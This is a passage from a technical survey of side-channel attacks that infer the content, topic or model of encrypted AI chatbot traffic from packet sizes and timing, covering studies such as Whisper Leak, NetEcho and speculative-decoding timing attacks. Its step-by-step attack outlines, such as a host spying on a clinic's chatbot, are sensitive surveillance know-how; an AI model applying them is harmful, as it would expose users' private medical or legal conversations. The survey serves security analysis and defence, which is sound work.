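The success rate fell from 53% to 28% on prompts about subjects outside UltraChat, a larger drop than imperfect traffic usually caused. Cloudflare ran the researchers' demonstration and reproduced its examples, but found that accuracy "varied immensely" with other responses and models. The company also pointed out that the attacker cannot check a guess against the true text. A guess can match every length and still be wrong, as the "I need a loan" example shows.

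### What providers have changed since 2024

Weiss and colleagues began warning companies on 1 February 2024. They report that Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic had not answered after six weeks of attempts to contact them, and that the other companies patched their systems within a month. Cloudflare, for example, added a field of random length to each message.

Token-by-token streaming continued after the patches. McDonald and Bar Or later estimated that most of the 28 models they tested sent about one token per message, using traffic from before a second round of fixes. In that round, OpenAI and xAI changed their services in August 2025, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October.

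By late 2025, according to *NetEcho*, the chat pages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini grouped tokens and padded the messages. DeepSeek's chat page still sent one token per packet. APIs mostly grouped tokens without padding them. *NetEcho* counted two tokens in 98% of packets from GPT-4o's API, whereas McDonald and Bar Or estimated one token per message for several of OpenAI's smaller models. The models may have differed, or each packet may have held two records, in which case the host could still measure the two tokens separately.

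The 2024 percentages therefore no longer describe the largest chat pages, but they remain the best starting point for services that still send unpadded tokens one at a time.

### Four hard cases

With the envelope from the earlier example, a one-word answer of "Yes" produces a 205-byte record and "No" a 204-byte one. An observer who knows that the user asked a yes-or-no question can tell them apart without a language model. But "positive" and "negative" both have eight letters, so a one-token test result would produce the same record size either way. An observer who doesn't know the question can infer almost nothing from a single length, because there is no surrounding text to narrow it down. Turning streaming off wouldn't protect the one-word answer, because the total length of an encrypted response remains visible, as *Time Will Tell* (2024) notes.

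The main UltraChat experiment covered general questions, so its success rates don't apply directly to program code. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov et al., 2026) used the same two-model design with a different signal. The attack program ran on the same computer as the AI model and monitored the processor's cache while the computer turned tokens back into text. It sorted the tokens into 64 groups by their cache patterns. Across several setups, the attack recovered the first segment for 50% to 90% of code responses and 26% to 62% of general chat responses, according to an AI judge. The paper attributes the higher rates to code's narrower range of likely tokens.

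Token lengths may reveal less about code than about ordinary text. For example, "a + b" and "a - b" have identical token lengths but compute different results, while the cache attack could at least sometimes distinguish such tokens. Code also has many brackets, operators and one-letter names, so the rule that a token of length 1 ends a segment would split it in the wrong places. An attacker would need a different rule and a model trained on code. Even then, a randomly generated password or access key in the code would stay hidden, because all random strings of the same length are equally likely.

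Weiss and colleagues assumed the text was in English. Their attack should be weaker on Chinese. Common Chinese characters take three bytes each in UTF-8, and many tokens are one or two characters long, so a large share of tokens would be 3 or 6 bytes. If half were 3 bytes and half were 6, each record would supply only one bit, compared with 3.3 bits in the ten-length example. Chinese also lacks the spaces that made punctuation stand out in English, and a Chinese full stop takes three bytes, the same as a one-character word. Even so, a long response in a predictable style might still reveal its topic.

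Assistants in 2024 often began responses with a boilerplate warning such as "As an AI language model, I don't have personal beliefs". The attack was particularly good at recognizing these openings, and some of its successes on first segments may be boilerplate, which reveals nothing private even when reconstructed perfectly. In those cases, an attacker must infer the topic from later segments, where the attack does worse. Its success rate was 45% over the first two segments and 38% over whole responses.

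Other stock openings do reveal the topic. Recipes often began with "Certainly! Here's a simple and classic recipe for", followed by the name of the dish. A refusal may repeat the request, so an observer could learn, for example, that someone asked for help with phishing.

### When the attack works for a host

A self-hosted service is now a more likely target than a large company's chat page. Suppose a clinic rents a confidential guest and runs an open model in it with vLLM, a widely used inference server. The server streams one token per record, and staff connect directly to the guest. The host can then attack in the following way:

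1. It downloads the same model and has it answer many medical questions.
2. It runs the answers through the model's public tokenizer and computes their length sequences. This requires only the text of the answers and no recorded traffic.
3. It trains one model on first segments and another on later ones.
4. It works out the envelope from its own copy of the server, or from the smallest records it sees.
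5. It subtracts the overhead from the clinic's records and translates the lengths into text.

The host knows when the clinic's guest sends a response, so unlike the 2024 eavesdropper, it doesn't have to search internet traffic for one. But if private instructions make the clinic's model write differently from the host's copy, the host might have to rely on training text that is only similar in style, as the attack on Copilot did.

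Weak protection in chat software makes this scenario plausible. *NetEcho* reports that popular tools for building chat pages, including Next.js and FastChat, did not support padding. If the server for such a page receives grouped or padded tokens from an AI company's API and passes them on one at a time, the token lengths become visible again on the connection to the user. A host that runs this server in one of its guests would see the encrypted records. vLLM adds some fields to the envelope, but they mostly stay the same from message to message and so cancel out.

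The attack fails in this simple form if the server pads its messages, compresses the stream, or mixes many users' responses in one encrypted connection. Speculative decoding weakens it, because the host then often learns only the combined length of several tokens. Even if all the conditions hold, the host can only guess the response and must infer the prompt from that guess. Weiss and colleagues note that inferring the prompt is easy when the assistant repeats the question before answering.

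The success rates of 53% for first segments on familiar topics and 28% for those on unfamiliar topics are rough guides. Both come from 2024 models and attack tools, and a newer attack model might do better. An operator can test the main condition, that record sizes reveal token lengths, without building an attack. The test is to record one response as it leaves the guest, subtract a constant from each record size, and compare the results with the token lengths.

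## Inferring topics and conversations from traffic patterns

Even when a service hides the lengths of individual tokens by grouping them, the sizes and timing of the records still form a pattern. An attacker can learn to recognise such patterns without decoding any words. The attacker records many conversations with known content, trains a classifier on the traces, and applies it to other people's traffic. This method comes from website fingerprinting, in which an observer uses encrypted traffic to work out which website someone is visiting.

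The attacker may want to classify the topic of a conversation, reconstruct its text, or identify the model that produced it. An attacker who can do one of these can't necessarily do the others. Suppose a patient asks the clinic's chatbot from the earlier example whether a rash could be shingles.

| Goal | A successful result | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the topic | "This conversation is about a skin disease" | Share of traces with the right label, or success at spotting one chosen topic |
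| Reconstruct the text | A prompt and response close to the real ones | Similarity between the guess and the original |
| Identify the model | "This guest runs Qwen3-14B" | Share of traces matched to the right model |

### Detecting one topic

In November 2025, McDonald and Bar Or at Microsoft published Whisper Leak, an attack that looks for a single sensitive topic. Their test topic was whether money laundering is legal. They had a language model write 100 phrasings of that question and sent each phrasing 100 times to each of 28 models from commercial providers. They also sent each model 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each. They added random spaces to make every prompt unique, so that providers could not reuse earlier responses. For each response, they recorded the sizes of the TLS records and the time between them.

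They trained three kinds of classifier to separate the money-laundering traces from the rest:

- LightGBM builds up to several thousand small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it.
- An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of the earlier steps. Theirs read each trace in both directions.
- The last classifier adapted BERT, an existing language model. They sorted sizes and gaps into 50 ranges each and gave every range its own symbol, so that the model could read a trace like a sentence.

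Each classifier trained on 80 of the phrasings and had to recognise responses to the other 20.

McDonald and Bar Or scored the classifiers by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of target conversations that the attacker detects. A stricter threshold for raising an alarm usually increases precision and lowers recall. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, so a perfect classifier scores 100%. Random guessing would score about 50% here because the data contained nearly as many money-laundering traces as unrelated ones.

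The best classifier scored 98% or more on 13 of the 28 models and above 97% on 17. (The figure in the paper's text is 17 models above 98%, which does not match its table.) The lowest score was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Scores were higher with record sizes alone than with timing alone on 24 models, often by a wide margin. On Mistral Large, for example, the scores were 100.0% with sizes and 64.3% with timing.

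Timing did better on three Gemini models and on a small Microsoft model. The Gemini models packed roughly 18 to 56 tokens into each message, which obscures the sizes of individual tokens. Grouping tokens doesn't explain all the differences. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Plus sent about four tokens at a time and still scored 99.1%, while Amazon's Nova Pro sent them one at a time and scored 77.5%.

All these data were collected before the providers' 2025 fixes, so the scores apply to services without that protection. With the fix in place, Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk on Azure.

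The experiment was also easier than real surveillance in some ways. The 100 phrasings include both "Is money laundering illegal?" and "Hey, is money laundering illegal?". If one was in the training set and the other in the test set, the classifier was tested on almost the same question it was trained on. The unrelated questions covered subjects such as rainbows and coding bootcamps. A classifier that can distinguish money laundering from these subjects may still confuse it with tax evasion or insider trading, and the experiment was not designed to test distinctions between such similar topics.

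A determined attacker could collect more data. McDonald and Bar Or gathered 121,111 traces for one model, GPT-4o on Azure, and all three classifiers kept scoring higher as the training data grew. Making the model's wording more random had no statistically significant effect.

### What 100% precision means for a rare topic

An AUPRC measured on nearly balanced data is a poor guide to how well an attacker could detect a topic that hardly anyone discusses. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic. For 17 models they report 100% precision at 20% recall, meaning the attacker would catch a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. For eight of those models they report the same precision at 50% recall. Microsoft concluded in its announcement that an internet provider or a government agency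 "could reliably identify users" who ask about sensitive topics.

This conclusion depends on a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose an observer watches one million unrelated conversations and 100 about money laundering. At 20% recall, the classifier catches 20 of the 100. If it also raises an alarm for just 0.1% of the unrelated conversations, it produces 1,000 false alarms, and only 2% of all alarms are correct. For a ratio of 10,000 to one,

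precision = r / (r + 10,000 f)

where r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, the share of unrelated conversations that set off an alarm. To support a claim of 100% precision, the test must include enough unrelated conversations to show that f is practically zero.

The paper does not state how many unrelated questions were in the test, but the number can be estimated from its precision figures. Four models have a precision of 10.5% at 50% recall, which by the formula implies a false-positive rate of about 1 in 2,346. A fifth of the 11,716 unrelated questions is 2,343, and McDonald and Bar Or held out the same fraction of the target phrasings. Each of the four models thus appears to have produced one false alarm among 2,343 questions. With no false alarms, the formula would give 100%, so a test of this size cannot produce any value between 10.5% and 100% at 50% recall.

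A test with no false alarms on 2,343 questions is still consistent with a false-positive rate high enough to make most alarms wrong. If the true false-positive rate is f, the probability of seeing no false alarm in n questions is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. With 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only rates above 3/2,343, or 0.13%. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce about 13 false alarms, while the single target conversation would produce 0.2 correct alarms on average. The guaranteed precision is therefore 0.2 / 13, or about 1.5%.

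| Unrelated questions tested without an error | Highest plausible false-positive rate | Guaranteed precision at 20% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2,343 | 0.13% | 1.5% |
| 11,716 | 0.026% | 7% |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 50% |
| 1,350,000 | 0.0002% | 90% |

McDonald and Bar Or repeated their experiment five times with new random splits. Even if the five test sets together covered all 11,716 unrelated questions without an error, the guarantee would rise only to 7%.

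The true precision may be much higher than these minimums. As the paper argues, clean results on 17 models make a very low error rate more believable, although all the tests drew on the same pool of unrelated questions. The paper also describes the figures as extrapolations from the test set and advises readers to interpret them conservatively. Microsoft's announcement adds that the volume and diversity of the data limit the figures. The evidence shows that the classifiers distinguish this topic well from random Quora questions, but not that an observer could search a popular chatbot's traffic without false alarms.

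Website fingerprinting research has long faced this problem. *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (2018) notes that earlier papers had discussed the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how rare the target is, without explicitly trying to solve it. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026) repeats the warning that even modest false-positive rates can make an attack impractical when few people visit the monitored pages.

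For a host, the ratio depends on the guest. If a law firm runs a private chatbot in a confidential guest and one in twenty conversations concerns money laundering, the same recall of 20% and the same worst-case false-positive rate of 0.13% would give a precision of 89%. This is probably too optimistic, because the firm's other conversations would also concern legal matters and would resemble the target more than Quora questions do.

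A host that can follow one user over time can also combine alarms. If one user in 10,000 regularly asks about the topic, then at the worst-case rate, a user whose conversation triggers an alarm has a 1.5% chance of being one of them. If the user's next conversation also triggers an alarm, the probability rises to about 71%. This calculation treats errors as independent, but they may not be, because someone who often asks about banking rules could trigger the same false alarm every time.

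### Reconstructing conversations from similar ones

*NetEcho*, a study from October 2025, aims to recover both the prompt and the response. The researchers first surveyed how AI companies and app developers deliver streamed text, and identified seven typical deployments. Only one, the chat pages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, had full protection, and the researchers attacked the other six.

They began with topic classification on two sets of about 10,000 prompts. The medical prompts described symptoms and asked which disease on a list fitted best. The legal prompts contained contract clauses, such as severability clauses, which keep the rest of a contract valid if a court strikes out one part. Each set had ten possible topics, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

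| Deployment | Protection in place | Medical topics correct | Legal topics correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chat page | None | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek's API | One to three tokens per packet | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| Chat pages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | Grouping and padding | Not attacked | Not attacked |
| GPT-4o's API | About two tokens per packet | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| A developer's chat page built on GPT | Grouping, but only between GPT and the developer | 92.0% | 89.2% |
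| A developer's chat page behind a padding service | Padding, but only between that service and the developer | 91.6% | 89.6% |
| vLLM's API with speculative decoding | A varying number of tokens per packet | 87.4% | 85.6% |

For the last two deployments, the researchers set up their own vLLM servers and simulated the protection. The classifier used the number of tokens that arrived together and their average character length. With token counts alone, it identified 73% of medical topics on DeepSeek's chat page but only 11% on GPT-4o's API, about the same as guessing, so accuracy there depended on the character lengths. These lengths became more useful when a developer's page split GPT's grouped tokens up again, which raised accuracy on medical topics from 73% to 92%.

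The full attack goes further, in the following steps:

1. The attacker uses the service as a customer, sends it thousands of prompts, and stores each conversation together with its trace.
2. Given a victim's trace, a classifier picks the likely topic. A retrieval program then finds the stored conversations that best match the trace. It consists of two neural networks, one for traces and one for text, which the attacker trains to give matching outputs for the same conversation.
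3. A language model on the attacker's computer reads the retrieved examples and writes a response in the same style. At each position, the attack removes all tokens whose length doesn't match the trace. If the trace reveals only the total length of a group, the attack heavily penalises groups with the wrong total.
4. A reasoning model looks at the retrieved prompts, ordered by how well their traces match, and proposes three prompts that the victim may have written.
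5. The attacker sends these guesses to the real service, records the new traces, and keeps the guess whose trace comes closest to the victim's. The new conversations join the stored ones, and the cycle runs up to three times.

Step 5 gives the attacker a partial check on each guess, which the 2024 attack on token lengths lacked.

The whole attack takes little money or computing time. The researchers paid AI companies $55 to attack 1,200 victim conversations and used about 150 GPU-hours on their own two graphics cards, or seven and a half minutes of GPU time per conversation.

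### How much of the conversation the traffic revealed

*NetEcho* reports that the attack recovers about 70% of the information in each conversation. This figure is an average of similarity scores, so it doesn't mean that the attacker learns 70% of the facts. One score is based on how many character edits it would take to turn the guess into the original, another on how many words the two share, and the last on how similar their meanings are, measured by the cosine similarity explained earlier.

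Conversations in the same data set already resemble each other. The prompts for two patients with different symptoms contain the same list of diseases and the same instructions, so most of the words match. The study also scored the stored conversations that the retrieval program found, before the attack had written any text. The following comparison averages all three scores over the six deployments.

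| Text | Similarity of retrieved conversations | Similarity after the full attack |
|---|---|---|
| Medical responses | 57% | 66% |
| Medical prompts | 80% | 83% |
| Legal responses | 63% | 83% |
| Legal prompts | 42% | 53% |
| Average | 60% | 71% |

The attack thus adds about eleven percentage points to the score of a similar stored conversation. But the program used the trace of the victim's traffic to select the stored conversations, so the traffic contributes to their scores too. Measuring its full contribution would require comparing the final scores with those of a random conversation from the same data set.

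The success rates need the same caution. *NetEcho* counts a conversation as recovered if the combined similarity of prompt and response is at least 50%, a threshold from a 2024 study by Weiss and colleagues. By this measure, the attack succeeded in about 95% of cases on average. But the retrieved conversations already had an average similarity of 69% on medical data and 52% on legal data, so copying a stored conversation would often have counted as a success.

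Legal responses provide better evidence of real reconstruction. On DeepSeek's chat page, where the traffic reveals the length of every token, the character-level score rose from 0.42 for retrieved conversations to 0.90. On GPT-4o's API, where the attacker knows only the combined length of about two tokens at a time, it reached just 0.49. Some of the improvement may come from the length rule, because matching token lengths puts the spaces between words in the right places. But the rise to 0.90 is too large for that to explain, which suggests that exact lengths and a predictable writing style can reveal much of a response's wording.

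*SkillWatermark* (2026), a study of leaks from AI agents, objects that *NetEcho* relies on the structured vocabulary of specialised fields. It also argues that such attacks work only if the victim's prompt appears in the training data, which cannot cover everything people might ask. The objection about vocabulary fits the medical results well. The claim about training data is too strong, because McDonald and Bar Or tested phrasings that were absent from their classifiers' training data, although some were nearly identical to phrasings in it.

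*NetEcho* also reports a test on a more varied legal data set, on which the researchers spent $1,000. It had 80,000 samples and 100 topics, some more than a hundred times as common as others. The classifier still found the right topic for 92% of conversations on the developer's chat page and 80% on GPT-4o's API. Similarity scores fell for the 5% of conversations least like any stored data, but averaged close to 50%. All the samples were contract clauses, so the results do not show how the attack would handle a user who switches from a contract to an unrelated subject, such as a family dispute.

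### Identifying the model and the type of request

Pouryousef and colleagues compared different attack goals on the same traffic. Their benchmark, from September 2026, contains 60,000 conversations between single users and AI models, and a separate set of tasks that several AI agents solve together. For the single-user part, they ran ten small models (roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters) from the public site Hugging Face on their own server. They sent each model 60 prompts, repeating every prompt 100 times. Most of the experiments used a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees by voting.

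The classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, according to the paper's abstract. A more detailed test, with one trace for each pair of model and prompt, gave 95.7%. Random guessing among the 10 candidates would give 10%. The classifier could also tell apart two models built from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one of which had received further training in scientific reasoning. With 20 candidates, accuracy fell only to 92%.

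A host may already know which model a guest runs, especially if the operator publishes its software for attestation. If the operator keeps the model secret, identifying it helps with other attacks. For example, the length rule in *NetEcho* requires a tokenizer similar to the victim's.

Pouryousef and colleagues also estimate how many bits of information burst sizes leak about which model is running. A burst is an unbroken run of data packets in one direction, and its size is the total number of bytes in it. An attacker who considers ten models equally likely needs log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits to identify the one running, and burst sizes supply an estimated 3.02 of those bits, or 91%. The estimate covers only the model's identity, not the content of prompts.

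With 0.30 bits missing, a rule from information theory called Fano's inequality limits any classifier using these features to about 97% accuracy. The random forest reached 87% with them.

Much of this information may come from how the serving software packages the response. The size of the smallest burst hardly varied between responses from the same model, and it took eight different values across the ten models. If it were constant for each model, it alone would provide between 2.8 and 2.9 bits. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that it reflects fixed records sent by the serving software. If the server includes the model's name in each message, differences in name length could explain the different sizes. An operator could remove that clue without changing how the model writes.

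Inferring the type of request was harder. The 60 prompts fell into six categories: summaries, code, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanations and harmful requests. Pouryousef and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model on 48 prompts and tested it on the remaining 12, rotating the prompts so that each was used for testing. From the response traffic alone, the classifiers chose the right category 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. They recognised 80% of the summaries but only 53% of the code requests, which they often mistook for mathematics. Both kinds of request tend to produce long, step-by-step answers.

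The abstract gives a higher accuracy for this task, 76.7%, but the paper does not explain that figure, and no result in its tables matches it. Adding the request traffic does not account for the difference, since that lowered the accuracy to 65.1%. The 67.4% figure is the better one to use because the paper describes the test behind it in detail.

Even that figure is less certain than 60,000 conversations would suggest, because the conversations repeat the same 60 prompts, ten for each category. Repeating them does not test how the classifier would handle a new subject. If each prompt counts as one independent test, the margin of error is roughly ±12 percentage points.

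Unlike in Whisper Leak, timing was the strongest single signal for the type of request, with 55% accuracy by itself compared with 49% for packet sizes. When the classifier had both, removing sizes reduced accuracy slightly more than removing timing did, so each supplied information that the other lacked.

### From closed worlds to real traffic

In a closed-world test, every trace belongs to one of a fixed set of known classes. *Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses* (2017) contrasts this with an open-world test, in which the attacker monitors some websites but the user may visit any website. The benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues is a closed-world test. If someone used an eleventh model, the classifier would still label it as one of the ten it was trained on, and it would assign a request for a poem to one of the six categories even though none fits.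 *NetEcho* likewise assumes that every conversation belongs to one of its topics. Whisper Leak comes closer to an open-world test because it tries to detect one topic against a varied background, but the background data for both training and testing come from Quora.

These studies also assume that the attacker can separate the traffic cleanly into conversations and has training data from the same system. The second assumption matters because accuracy falls when the traffic differs from the training data. When Pouryousef and colleagues changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's wording is, accuracy at identifying models fell from 93% to between 75% and 89%. Rewording the prompts reduced it to about 70%.

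*New Approaches to Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (2014) argues that closed-world tests are useful for comparing attacks and defences, although they cannot show whether an attack will succeed in the real world. Defenders of these tests also argue that an attacker can extend a closed-world classifier to an open world, and that improving the first improves the second. By this reasoning, the benchmark's comparison of burst sizes with other signals remains useful even if its accuracy figures do not apply to real-world traffic.

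The other reply is that the closed-world assumption sometimes holds. *How Unique is Your .onion?* (2017) studied onion services, websites that people can reach only through Tor. There were few enough of them for an attacker to collect traces of every one. The study also aimed to find the worst case for the defender, which is reasonable when an operator has to decide how much protection to add.

A confidential guest with a narrow purpose can be a closed world in this sense. A service that sorts contract clauses into 100 types closely resembles the larger legal test in *NetEcho*, while a general chatbot does not. The host's position in the network doesn't change this, because the range of topics depends on the users.

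| Assumption in the studies | How well a host can meet it |
|---|---|
| The attacker can capture the traffic | Fully, since the guest's packets pass through equipment that the host controls |
| The attacker can separate conversations | Easily with direct connections, but poorly when many users share one encrypted connection |
| The attacker knows the model | Usually, if the operator publishes the software or uses a well-known public model |
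| The attacker has training data from the same system | Often, but private instructions or extra training can make the host's copy differ |
| Every conversation belongs to a known class | Only if the service has a narrow purpose |
| The topic is common enough to keep false alarms manageable | Only if many of the service's users discuss it |

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) considers the same methods for a company that wants to find unauthorised AI agents on its computers. It notes that traffic analysis requires a capture point and separate classifiers for each agent and provider, yields only a probability, and does not show which user or program is responsible. A host already has a capture point and knows which customer rents each guest. It still has to train a classifier for every model and topic that interests it, and retrain it when an update changes the way a model writes.

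A host must also choose how widely to search. A host that watches only the clinic's guest can train its classifier on medical conversations and the clinic's own model. If it instead applies one classifier to every AI service on its machines, unrelated conversations increase much faster than relevant ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, which could easily go undetected in a test on 2,343 questions, 100,000 unrelated conversations a day would produce 50 false alarms.

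## What the timing of tokens reveals

In most of these attacks, record sizes revealed more than timing did. But padding every record to the same size doesn't hide the timing if the service sends output as soon as the model produces it. The host can still see how long the model took to process the prompt, how quickly the tokens followed and when they stopped.

A model responds in two stages. In the prefill stage, it processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token. In the decode stage, it produces the remaining tokens one after another. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, a study of timing leaks from shared caches, divide the user's wait accordingly. For a response of N tokens,

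total duration = TTFT + g₂ + g₃ + … + g_N

where TTFT is the time to the first token and gᵢ is the inter-token interval between tokens i − 1 and i. If the first token takes 230 milliseconds and 299 more follow at intervals of 30 milliseconds, the response lasts 9.2 seconds.

| Signal | What drives it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | Prompt length, how much of the prompt is in a cache, waiting behind other requests | Whether the service recently processed the same opening text |
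| Inter-token interval | Model, hardware, load from other users, sometimes how predictable the text is | Which model is running, and sometimes the kind of text |
| Total duration | Mainly the number of output tokens | How long the response is, even without streaming |

Each extra prompt token delays a request only slightly. *Isonomy*, a November 2026 study of timing leaks during prefill, reports that 98,000 extra tokens delayed a request by about 1.4 seconds at Anthropic and 0.4 seconds at OpenAI. At Anthropic's rate, 300 extra tokens would add only about 4 milliseconds. The host can estimate prompt length more easily from the size of the encrypted request, which it can see.

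The host can learn more about the model from the intervals. In the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, the median gap between response packets ranged from about 19 to 52 milliseconds across ten models. Timing alone identified the right model 66.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The models and the recording program ran on the same server, so internet delays did not distort the timings. A host watching a single-user guest would have similar conditions.

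### How speculative decoding exposes predictable text

In ordinary decoding, a model takes about as long to produce an easy token as a hard one, so the intervals depend little on the words. Speculative decoding changes this. It typically makes responses two to five times faster, and it works in rounds:

1. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, for example three.
2. The large model checks all three in one pass, which takes much less time than producing them one by one.
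3. The large model accepts the drafted tokens up to the first one it disagrees with and rejects the rest.
4. The large model adds one token of its own, and the next round begins.

When the small model drafts three tokens, each round yields one to four tokens. Its drafts are more accurate for predictable text, so such text arrives in larger bursts.

Suppose each round takes 40 milliseconds, and two users each receive a 12-token response. One user asked for numbers in order and the other for random numbers.

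| Response | Tokens in each round | Total tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in order | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 120 ms |
| Random numbers | 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 1, 2, 1 | 12 | 320 ms |

If the server sends one record per token, the host sees records leave in clusters of four for the ordered numbers and mostly alone for the random ones. If the server puts each round's tokens into one record, the record's size grows with the number of tokens. A classifier could also use the order of the bursts to distinguish the second row's response from one with the same bursts in reverse order, even though both would have the same length and duration.

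The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) therefore treats this as a leak through packet sizes and the boundaries between rounds, with elapsed time possibly contributing.

### Attacks on speculative decoding

These attacks originate in a Google DeepMind study, *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024). Carlini and Nasr ran open models with five techniques of this kind and recorded only the times between encrypted packets. Their classifier almost always distinguished a request for the first 50 numbers from a request for 50 random ones. After several exchanges, it also distinguished conversations about medical advice from conversations about coding 89.5% to 99.8% of the time. The users in that test discussed only those subjects, so the classifier just had to choose between two known topics.

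Carlini and Nasr then tested commercial services. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered easy and hard questions equally fast, but GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 was twice as fast on the easy ones. On GPT-3.5, the attack distinguished the two number requests with 94.7% accuracy. On Claude 3 Opus, accuracy was only 60% at first because the server sometimes put several tokens into one packet. Each token came in its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so they could count the tokens from the packet's size and correct the timings, which raised accuracy to 100%. On ChatGPT's web page, timing and sizes together revealed whether a question was about medicine or programming about 80% of the time, and identified its language from among ten about half the time.

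The observer in these commercial tests was on the machine that hosted the user's virtual machine, at the opposite end of the connection from the host of a confidential AI service. The observer's timings therefore included internet delays.

A classifier trained on timing patterns can also go out of date. After about a month, the one for GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model, while the one for Claude still worked. The timing patterns of a confidential guest may be more stable. If the guest's operator publishes each new software version for attestation, the host also learns when to retrain its classifier.

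*When Speculation Spills Secrets* examined the number of tokens per round more closely, estimating it from packet sizes. The attacker tried to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked, having recorded responses to all 50 beforehand. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. The paper reports the following accuracy for four forms of speculative decoding, at a low and a high temperature.

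| Technique | Where the drafted tokens come from | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A store of earlier conversations | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Token sequences the large model produced earlier | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | A predictor that uses the large model's internal features | 77.6% | 24.0% |

The attacker was much more accurate when it knew the exact questions. With reworded questions, the best accuracy fell to about 19% for LADE, 20% for BiLD and 40% for REST. In another test, the attacker trained on a separate list of common diseases and then named a disease with similar symptoms in 23% to 36% of cases, compared with 6% for guessing from that list.

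The EAGLE test used a remote vLLM server more than 1,500 miles from the user, with the observer on the network between them. The observer could identify 77.6% of the questions from packet sizes, but only 14.4% from the times between packets. Under simulated heavy load, the accuracy from timing fell to 6.4%. The study concludes that sizes are the more robust signal. The accuracy from sizes was identical with and without load at every temperature, which suggests that the simulation changed only the times.

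The comparison understates the role of timing, because the size-based attack also used timing to find the rounds, by adding up the sizes of all packets that arrived within 55 milliseconds of each other. A host has more accurate timings, so it could probably separate the rounds more cleanly. It might then do better than 14.4% with timing alone, but this is untested. Forough and colleagues noted in 2026 that nobody had systematically studied side channels from speculative decoding inside confidential hardware.

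*Wiretapping LLMs* (Soleimani, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses the sizes and timing of encrypted packets to work out how large each token is and whether speculative decoding or a similar optimisation produced it. An observer on the network tried to infer private attributes of users of medical and financial applications. Accuracy was 71% to 92% on a vLLM service and 50% to 90% on ChatGPT. The 50% figure is hard to interpret without the number of possible answers, because it would be useless for a yes-or-no attribute but high for one with ten values. Soleimani and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether an observer can tell two conversations apart.

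### Estimating length from total duration

If a service sends the whole response at once, the host cannot count tokens or see bursts, but it can still measure the time between request and response. *Time Will Tell* uses this time to estimate the number of output tokens. With open models on a local machine, the correlation between response time and token count was at least 0.987, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship.

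The token count can reveal the language of a translation, because tokenizers cut some languages into smaller pieces than others. Suppose two responses are each 600 bytes long and the model produces a token every 20 milliseconds. If the first averages four bytes per token, it has 150 tokens and takes 3 seconds. If the second averages two bytes per token, it has 300 tokens and takes 6 seconds. The observer divides the size of a response by its duration and compares the result with known translations. The ratio of output size to input size is a second clue.

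The researchers tested this between a user in Ohio and a server in Oregon, with three translation models and 10 to 12 candidate languages. Average precision was between 76% and 83%. The attack always recognised Chinese and Russian but often confused similar languages such as Spanish and Portuguese. These results required 50 translations into the same language. In a test that gave the attacker the exact token counts for one of the models, success fell from 82.5% with 50 translations to 48% with one.

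The length of a response can also reveal a model's decision. Some services ask a model to choose between two labels and explain its choice. Models tend to write longer explanations for one label than for the other. The attack used response times measured over the internet to identify GPT-4o's label correctly 74.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The prompts in that test contained example answers that exaggerated the difference in length. With neutral examples and exact token counts, the success rate on Google's Gemma 2 was between 63% and 67%.

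A newer attack times a model's response without observing network traffic. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly times its own access to the machine's main memory. Access slows down while a model on another GPU in the same machine generates text. The program uses how long the slowdown lasts to estimate the response's length and whether the model refused to answer. The host of a confidential guest can already time packets, so it would need this kind of attack only if the service disguised its traffic, for example by sending at a fixed rate.

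### Cached prompts and the time to the first token

During prefill, the model computes a set of numbers for each token of the prompt, called keys and values, which it needs for every later token. Many services keep them in a KV cache. If a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, the model reuses the stored numbers and processes only the rest. Yan and Zhang model the time to the first token without a cache hit as

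TTFT ≈ a + bL

where L is the number of tokens in the prompt, a is a fixed delay and b is the extra time per token. If a is 30 milliseconds and b is 0.2 milliseconds, a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes 230 milliseconds. If the cache already holds the first 800, only 200 remain and the time falls to about 70 milliseconds.

This becomes a leak when several customers share a cache. An attacker who knows how another customer's prompt begins can send that opening followed by a guess at the next word. A fast first token suggests the guess was right, and the attacker moves on to the following word. Three published attacks of this kind succeeded 59% to 92% of the time against an unprotected 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model when they were allowed the most guesses.

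Giving each customer a separate cache stops these attacks, but the service loses the time it saved by sharing. Yan and Zhang built Mirage to keep the shared cache and disguise the timing:

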